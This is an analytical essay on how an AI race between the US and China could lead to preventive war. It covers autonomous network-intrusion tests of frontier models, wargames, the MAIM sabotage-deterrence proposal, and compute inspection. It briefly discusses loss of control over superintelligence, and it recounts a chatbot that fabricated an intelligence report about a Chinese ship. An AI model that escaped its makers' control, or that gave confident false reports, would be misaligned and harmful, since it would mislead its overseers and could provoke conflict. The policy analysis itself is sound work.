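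Evidence on the cyber ability of AI has changed quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network had strong security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

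The institute had spent five months building the test, and its chief executive said he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test typically took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

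But the test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The security company Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 per cent on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

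These findings are strong evidence that AI can now do skilled offensive work cheaply and that this ability is growing fast. They provide little evidence about defended military networks, where people look for intruders and respond to them, and even less about isolated nuclear command systems. A surprise attack would also require the attacker to hold access to many systems at once, keep it hidden for weeks or months, and then use it at a chosen hour, and none of these tests measured whether AI can do that.

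Defenders will use AI too, though perhaps more slowly. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If that is true everywhere, every country becomes more vulnerable and none gains control. Fearon sees a small benefit for peace, since a general who suspects intruders in his own systems has less confidence in any complicated operation.

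Fearon makes one important exception, for a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's. Such a state would gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic, but the results of late 2026 make it more plausible than it was when he wrote. It is close to the gap that Bauschard describes.

### Economic growth and the delay before a weapon exists

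AI might also give one country so much wealth that its rivals could not compete. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that national power may come to depend on AI chips, because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees. Parrack estimates that the United States could run at least nine times as many of these agents as China, in its armed forces as well as its economy. An advantage of that size might well decide a long war fought without nuclear weapons, as American industry did against Japan.

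A lead in AI would matter much less against a nuclear state, and North Korea is again Fearon's example. He also stresses how long it takes to turn an idea into a working force. Even if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, someone would still have to build factories, and the armed forces would have to change their training and settle arguments between departments. Fearon therefore suspects that the country that uses AI to reform its arms industry will gain the most, and such reform is partly a political task.

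This delay also gives rivals time to develop similar AI before the leader's new weapons are ready. Automated factories could shorten the delay, and a leader far enough ahead in robotics might build in months what now takes years. But as Bauschard points out, the country with the best model may not have the most robots.

Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender in ordinary battles, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. The slow fighting in Ukraine supports this guess. But he accepts that the first country to use AI well might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

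A lead in AI could therefore decide some wars, especially against a country without nuclear weapons or over something that neither side values enough to risk its cities. That advantage would be large, but well short of the world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The evidence so far gives no good reason to expect a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power with well-protected forces. It doesn't rule one out either, because Fearon and Geist argue from what people now know about physics, computing and organisations, and those who think AI could provide such an advantage expect superintelligence to add to that knowledge.

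### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Supporters of such a race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whoever builds it first, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. In their reply, Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument.

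The first of these assumptions holds only if the advance is sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and only if it overcomes nuclear deterrence. But a Chinese government that accepted these assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Such an attack would be preventive, although Katzke and Futerman call it preemptive.

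They see only three ways for a state to race without running this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The state might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the state can't be sure of winning either.

Racing is dangerous on these assumptions even if nobody attacks. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden advance would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

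The argument does not show that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right, the reasons for racing and for attacking are both much weaker. An attack would also make sense only if it could delay the project long enough to justify risking nuclear retaliation, and the argument does not settle whether any government would take that risk. But it does create a problem for officials who say in public that whoever wins the race will dominate the world. If Chinese leaders believe them, they have less reason to let the United States finish first.

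## When leaders might attack over AI

Leaders who believe AI will let a rival dominate them could attack it, whether or not they are right. In 2025, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, set out which beliefs would make such an attack more likely. Both versions of their study find that war over AGI is unlikely, and that the danger is relatively greater from a state trying to keep a monopoly than from a state trying to prevent one. The working paper makes this comparison for preventive wars, while the other version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes it for preventive attacks. Both base their conclusions on three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to the use of force.

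### What would make an attack attractive

The newsletter Import AI quotes four variables from the second version, including the kind of power shift that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

If the leader's advantage would last, a lagging rival would have a strong reason to act early, since it could never catch up. The leader would be most tempted to attack if it thought its advantage would last only until someone else built AGI, because one successful attack might then make a lead of a few months permanent.

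Leaders also have to judge how well force would work. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the AI may exist elsewhere, and the researchers still know how they built it. Iraq started a secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor, and a government that lost its data centres could likewise rebuild them underground.

Leaders would have to weigh an attack's effectiveness against its risks, because the methods that would do the most damage to a rival's AI project are also the most likely to start a major war. A cyberattack might be cheap and easy to deny, but delay a project by only a few weeks. Conquest would end the project, but neither the United States nor China could conquer the other without unacceptable losses.

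The last factor is how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger. Moltke was willing to fight in 1914 partly because he thought war was certain anyway. A government that expected peace with a stronger rival would have much less to gain by attacking, even if it foresaw a very large shift in power.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a leader wants to lose as little as possible on average, and attacking risks a nuclear war in which the country would lose everything.

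| Belief | Sceptical leader | Convinced leader | Convinced leader, weak strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival's AGI works as feared | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the rival would then use it against the country | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of everything the country would then lose | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss without an attack | 5% | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that a strike stops the project | 40% | 40% | 10% |
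| Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war | 2% | 30% | 9% |

The expected loss, w, is the product of the first three rows. The last row is the risk of nuclear war at which attacking and waiting are equally bad. It equals wq / (1 − w(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a strike stops the project.

The sceptical and convinced leaders can agree about the strike and still make opposite decisions. The sceptical leader would accept at most a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, even if the strike were certain to work, while the convinced leader would accept up to 30 per cent for a strike that would probably fail. In this example, beliefs about AI therefore matter more than beliefs about the attack, although leaders have less reason to attack a project that is hard to destroy.

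### Keeping a monopoly

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. A laggard trying to prevent its rival from gaining a monopoly would have to attack in the second phase. A leader trying to keep its monopoly would attack in the third.

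A leader with AGI would know roughly what it could do, whereas a laggard would be risking war over a forecast. In the calculation above, this difference alone could turn a sceptic into a believer, which is a good reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's comparison. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, partly because its officers expected a long war, and a leader with AGI could expect the same of a war with a rival that could still retaliate.

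The phases could also be hard to tell apart, Stokes warns, if AGI neither arrives at a distinct moment nor is visible from outside. A government might then not realise it had a monopoly until its rival had caught up.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also used role-play to study how American officials might reason about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. As in the other exercises in the series, participants acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the president. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

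The participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company wanted direct government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

Participants had to decide how much to believe both claims. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and some saw a chance to give them sensitive or even classified data. Participants debated what harm would follow if China reached AGI before an American company. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

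Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This fits Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs about first-mover advantage affect how much risk people will take, though none of it amounts to a decision to attack.

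An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that wargames are valuable for showing how and why players make their decisions, as well as what they decide. This is especially true of games played only once or twice. Two Moonshots is useful evidence of this kind because it shows which arguments people found persuasive and what they wanted to know.

It is much weaker evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage *causes* aggression. Participants who already distrusted China may have found a Chinese advantage easier to believe. RAND could test whether the belief causes aggression by telling half the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would soon fade.

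The exercise also cannot show how a Chinese leader would respond, since participants advised only the American president. They risked neither their careers nor anyone's life, and they knew from the scenario that China was racing, whereas real officials would have to find that out. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. More runs can show whether a pattern holds among such players, but not whether a president would behave like them. Leaders may also ignore an exercise's findings. In 1941, Japan's Total War Research Institute predicted defeat, and Japan went to war a few months later.

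### Disbelief, copying and nuclear weapons

Many leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence or experience of it. They warn that this complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes preventive war less likely. Import AI describes a dilemma, since telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

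But this disbelief may not last. The American treasury secretary has already said that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to risk war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

A laggard that does believe in AGI may still prefer copying it to going to war. The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly with help from spies inside the American bomb project. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. This "fast-follower" strategy is far less destructive than a war, but it works only if the follower can catch up before the leader uses its advantage. It should therefore appeal most to governments that expect AGI to change the balance of power slowly.

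In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller compares a state losing the AI race to Japan in 1941. The comparison helps to show when copying would not be enough. Japan needed oil, which it could not copy, and its planners could calculate roughly when their stocks would run out. A country behind in AI can learn from published research, imitate a rival's products or steal its models, and it has no forecast as clear as Japan's of when its last chance will come.

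But AI also depends on advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. If China had no other way to get enough of them, its position would be closer to Japan's. The restrictions might keep China from catching up and give it a reason to act before it fell further behind. However, China can build its own chip industry, while Japan had almost no oil of its own to develop.

Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

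The crisis is good evidence that a government will sometimes run such a risk over a power shift, but weaker evidence that it would attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and his generals wanted to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade and then made a deal with Khrushchev. A data centre would be a less obvious threat than a missile site, so a president would find it harder to persuade allies and the public to support bombing it.

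### The rational case for attacking

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, believes the rational case for war could be strong. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, he applies Fearon's commitment problem to superintelligence. States often keep treaties because they would lose trade and military cooperation if they broke them. Other countries could not inflict such losses on a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so they could put little trust in its earlier promises. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 per cent likely to gain that advantage. Its rivals would then depend on its goodwill for their independence.

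Delaney thinks other countries would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and leave them alone. He therefore thinks the best way to reduce the danger is probably to find a way to make such promises binding.

Some readers of the essay disagreed with its premises. One, who had studied the question for some time, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would spread gradually, much as those of computers did. If so, there might be no single moment that alarmed a rival enough to make it attack.

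Powell's model shows how much the disagreement over these percentages matters. Suppose one of two evenly matched states is about to build superintelligence. If this gives it a 50 per cent chance of becoming unbeatable and otherwise changes nothing, its chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The other state should then attack only if it expects war to destroy less than 20 per cent of what is at stake. If the chance of becoming unbeatable is 10 per cent, that limit falls to just under 5 per cent. Even if the first state were certain to become unbeatable, the limit would be only a third.

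An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than that. On these figures, Delaney's argument justifies an attack only if leaders also think they can probably keep the fighting limited, which is similar to the belief in a short war in earlier cases. Leaders might accept a more destructive war if they expected the stronger state to dictate all the terms, as in Fearon's version of the model. A state that expects to lose everything in peace would prefer any war that leaves it with something, but it would gain nothing from a nuclear war that left it with nothing.

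### Taiwan and false alarms

AI could also contribute to a war that starts over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The dispute over Taiwan's status would exist without AI, but an AI race would give both governments more to lose by backing down.

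Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret cyberattacks could lead to a war that both sides expect to win. The attacker would be confident because it had broken into its rival's systems, and the rival would be confident because it had not noticed the break-in.

AI can also mislead officials directly. Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. Biddle's title probably overstates the danger, because the two governments could have settled a clash over one ship. But the mistake was still dangerous, even though it came from an ordinary language model and didn't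 depend on anyone believing in superintelligence.

### What China appears to believe

Nobody outside China's leadership knows how much power it expects AGI to bring, but its public behaviour does not suggest an all-out race. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a "messy" mixture of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides those in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry.

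Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people and companies linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world. Some of them may believe it, but technology companies also benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this story becomes widely accepted.

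Chinese reactions to Stokes's work offer some further evidence. He recommended that American officials rehearse ways to keep China from reaching AGI, and suggested that they consider military strikes on Chinese data centres. Wilkins (2026) was among those who reported the idea in the United States, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. In China, the news site Guancha ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title describes the idea as "utterly reckless". The article objects to using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and warns that this would push technological competition towards war. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News published comments by Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose title attributes the proposal to American anxiety.

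These articles are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping or his generals think. They may call AGI hypothetical to make an American proposal look absurd, and a government that feared American AGI would have reasons to hide that fear. But the articles do show how quickly an idea from a Washington think tank can reach the Chinese public as a threat. According to Guancha's title, the think tank proposed an attack, although Stokes had asked the government to study one. If such talk is repeated often enough, it could persuade Chinese leaders that conflict is inevitable, which would make an attack more likely, according to Burdette and Demelash.

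In May 2026 Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If China's leaders do see AGI as one technology among several, they have little reason to risk nuclear war over an American lead. But a sudden American breakthrough could change their minds much faster than diplomats could negotiate an agreement.

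## What a state can know about a rival's AI

China's leaders could react to an American breakthrough in AI only if they knew about it, and the same is true of American leaders and a Chinese breakthrough. Each government can see much of what goes into the other's AI, such as chips, buildings and electricity, but far less of the systems that result, especially if a company or an army keeps its best system secret.

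### Counting chips and counting missiles

Advanced chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs many of them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML supplies essential machines from the Netherlands. A government can use chip sales to estimate how many chips a rival has. It can also photograph large data centres from space and estimate how much electricity they use. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it.

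In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains why a state could not fully assess a rival's AI even if it knew where all the world's chips were. A country can operate a data centre on another country's territory, so the location doesn't reveal who controls it. The same chips can serve many purposes, and Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could distinguish military from civilian computing. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI from the same hardware.

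Missiles and army divisions are easier to assess than AI because they are physical things that can be located and counted. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had very few. Counts can still be badly wrong. Halder expected about 200 Soviet divisions and met 360, though he could discover his mistake by counting again. A new algorithm could make a data centre several times as useful without changing how it looks in satellite photographs.

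Outsiders cannot test unreleased models. They may learn that an army has bought an AI system, but not how well its officers use it. A rival's threshold for attacking is even harder to discover, because its leaders may not have decided on one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to use the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, depends on good intelligence about these things.

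Spies can fill some of the gaps in what a state knows about a rival's AI, since AI companies cannot yet reliably keep them out. The state may therefore know more than it appears to, and the rival often can't tell what the spies have learned.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how researchers measure it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one index and uses it to work out how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Other estimates compare scores directly. Business Today (2026) reports one from Stanford University's AI Index, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gives a third in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). 박 (2026),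 in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, gives results from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Estimate from | Comparison | Chinese models' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Time behind American models on a combined index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Performance of the top models | 2.7 per cent |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Model performance | 6 per cent |
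| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance of the top models | About 3 per cent |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Overall score on a combined index | 3 points |

These sources also disagree about which country has been ahead. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American, while Stanford's researchers wrote that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". The June and October percentages were described as record lows, but both are higher than Stanford's figure for March, so the figures must come from different scales.

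A small gap in percentage scores can also mean a large difference in failure rates. If one model solves 98 per cent of a set of problems and another solves 95 per cent, the second fails two and a half times as often. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how fast the leader is improving. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 index points, or four months. Epoch AI also found that scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation is that the best models improved faster than usual in 2026.

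Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and a Chinese model's apparent standing depends on which American model they compare it with. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Rivals may also be unable to test the strongest models. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to the OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

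Chinese companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger American one, a method called distillation, which makes it harder to judge what they could do alone. The resulting model may score nearly as well as the American one, but its makers might progress more slowly if they lost access to American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind as they faced chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

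The best released Chinese models were therefore probably some months behind the best released American ones in 2026. None of these comparisons covers models that either country keeps private.

### A discovery that outsiders could not see

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before telling the public. The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

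They said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

American agencies had given the first public warning three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from that day. Three agencies said in one that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true if the flaws are serious but very few people know how to exploit them.

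A Chinese official reading this would learn that American companies had found flaws in codes people still use, but not which codes, or how long the Americans had known. There is no public evidence that American spies have used the flaws, but the official could not rule it out.

American officials have a similar problem. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a Chinese laboratory might find them too, and would not have to announce them. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs".

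### Two opposite errors

A government can overrate or underrate a rival. In Fearon's model, the effect depends on whether it misjudges how the rival would fare in a war now or in a later one.

| Estimate of the rival's chance of winning | Mistake about a war now | Mistake about a war later |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Attacking looks worse | Attacking looks better |
| Too low | Attacking looks better | Attacking looks worse |

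In the earlier numerical example, with a war cost of 0.2, the declining state should wait if its rival has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and a 35 per cent chance later. If it overestimates its rival's progress and expects a 40 per cent chance later, it will attack. It will also attack if it correctly expects 35 per cent later but thinks the rival's chance today is only 25 per cent. Each of these errors is only five percentage points, and nobody knows how many percentage points a seven-month lead in AI is worth.

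A government that overestimates how capable a rival's AI will become could attack a project that poses little danger. It might see a huge data centre under construction, read a company's boasts and conclude that superintelligence is months away, when the company is only building another commercial product. The United States made a similar mistake when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier.

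Underrating a rival's present strength is dangerous because it makes an attack look safe. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) points out that China has dozens of strong AI developers. One of them, DeepSeek, was little known until its success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology companies in early 2025. A government that missed a developer like that might sabotage the projects it knew about and leave the most important one running. It might also expect little retaliation from a rival whose best cyberweapons it had never seen.

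A government can make both mistakes at once by thinking of a rival's AI as weak now but dangerous later, as Hitler thought of the Soviet Union in 1941.

Secrecy makes these errors harder to correct, and so does the incentive to bluff that Fearon described. A country that is behind might exaggerate its progress to discourage an attack, while one close to a breakthrough might hide it for the same reason. A rival's silence could therefore mean that it has made no progress or that it is close to a breakthrough.

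Companies exaggerate too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a Chinese firm called Jing'an boasted of tracking more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate US stealth communications but still found the rise of such firms worrying. A foreign government has to decide how much of such a boast to believe, because a government that dismisses all of it may overlook a real ability to track ships.

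An honest government would also struggle to prove its claims. A country can display a missile and still use it later, but if it shows that it can break a particular code, its rival can stop using that code. A country also has no simple way to prove that it has no secret model.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, broke the story of the mistaken intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence report had circulated during the war with Iran.

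*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error spread. The analyst who wrote the report asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation only when they examined the evidence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake.

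The four sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. These gaps make it hard to judge how close the two countries came to a clash. The account of how the error spread is more specific. It is plausible because officers are used to trusting reports in that format, and the second use of AI made a guess look like checked intelligence.

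The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before. Different parts of the American military use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the output. A similar mistake about a rival's secret AI project could be harder to catch, because analysts would have less reliable evidence to check it against.

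### Is it safer to go faster?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain approach to AGI, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it would do. She draws on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other.

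Kreps would prefer rapid progress that rivals can follow through published test results, estimates of computing power and information about new models. She also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous by helping leaders predict how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions. Rivals could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and present their forecasts. She recognises that AI can invent facts and that such errors can build up over several steps, so she wants armed forces to test their systems and agree in advance how to handle mistakes. The false ship report supports that advice but also shows how far armed forces are from being able to rely on AI in a crisis.

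Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival keeps quiet. Her argument also depends mostly on progress being visible, but rapid progress may not be. AI advanced quickly in 2026, but the public learned of the cryptographic discoveries only when the companies and the government chose to disclose them. Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened security around their most capable models.

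Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because competition tempts companies to cut corners, and he finds evidence of this in how they test new models. Some companies used to hold models back for many months, but by 2025 external testing typically lasted days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

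Brundage expects similar pressure on governments. Like Mueller, he thinks a state could attack out of fear of losing its nuclear deterrent, even on incomplete information. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but the situation in AI can change within weeks.

He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for AI safety and security, and to check compliance with methods modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections. He doesn't call for AI development to stop. One method would be to account for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if a country can show what most of its chips were doing, the rest, which he calls "dark compute", could have done only a limited amount in secret.

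How much dark compute is acceptable depends on algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor. Suppose a country can account for 95 per cent of its computing power, and a dangerous project would need 10 per cent. The missing 5 per cent is too little for a secret project. If a better algorithm cut the requirement to 4 per cent, the missing 5 per cent would be enough, even if the country had added no chips.

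Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at very different times. Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, so faster progress could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If AGI is only a few years away, going faster would barely shorten the uncertain period and would leave less time to build an inspection system.

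Powell's model gives another reason to prefer a slower pace, since gradual progress would give a rival less reason to attack. But the rival would have to see that progress was gradual. If China could not check whether an American slowdown was real, it might suspect that the work was continuing in secret.

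## Threats against AI projects and the alternatives

A government that cannot tell how advanced a rival's AI project is may use threats to hold it back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that the United States and China were already deterring each other in this way, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their account, neither country tries to dominate the world through AI because each expects the other to sabotage the attempt. Critics reply that such threats would make war more likely, and they have proposed ways to make an attack less useful or less tempting.

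### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would rather disable a rival's superintelligence project than wait for it to succeed or fail. A rival that built superintelligence and kept control of it might dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might destroy them all. They call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction," after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being attacked.

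They describe the possible responses as a ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. At the top, the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. Everything above espionage is a preventive attack, though much of it falls well short of war. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one, so rivals will deter each other without a treaty. To keep this balance stable, they want each side to make clear how it might respond at each stage of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want both sides to improve their cyber abilities, so that they can sabotage a project without bombing it, and to build data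 centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Finally, they recommend keeping large stocks of AI chips away from governments and groups that threats would not deter.

Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, and AI systems might eventually carry them out without revealing company secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear that it would soon be unable to stop the project. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. They want the standoff to delay superintelligence while governments work out how to check on one another, but they do not want it to last for decades.

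### Detection and red lines

In 2025 Michael Mazarr, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, which Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since restated. They doubted that either government would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and they saw no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks later replied to his critics in an essay with Adam Khoja. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, draws on both sides and adds arguments of his own. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

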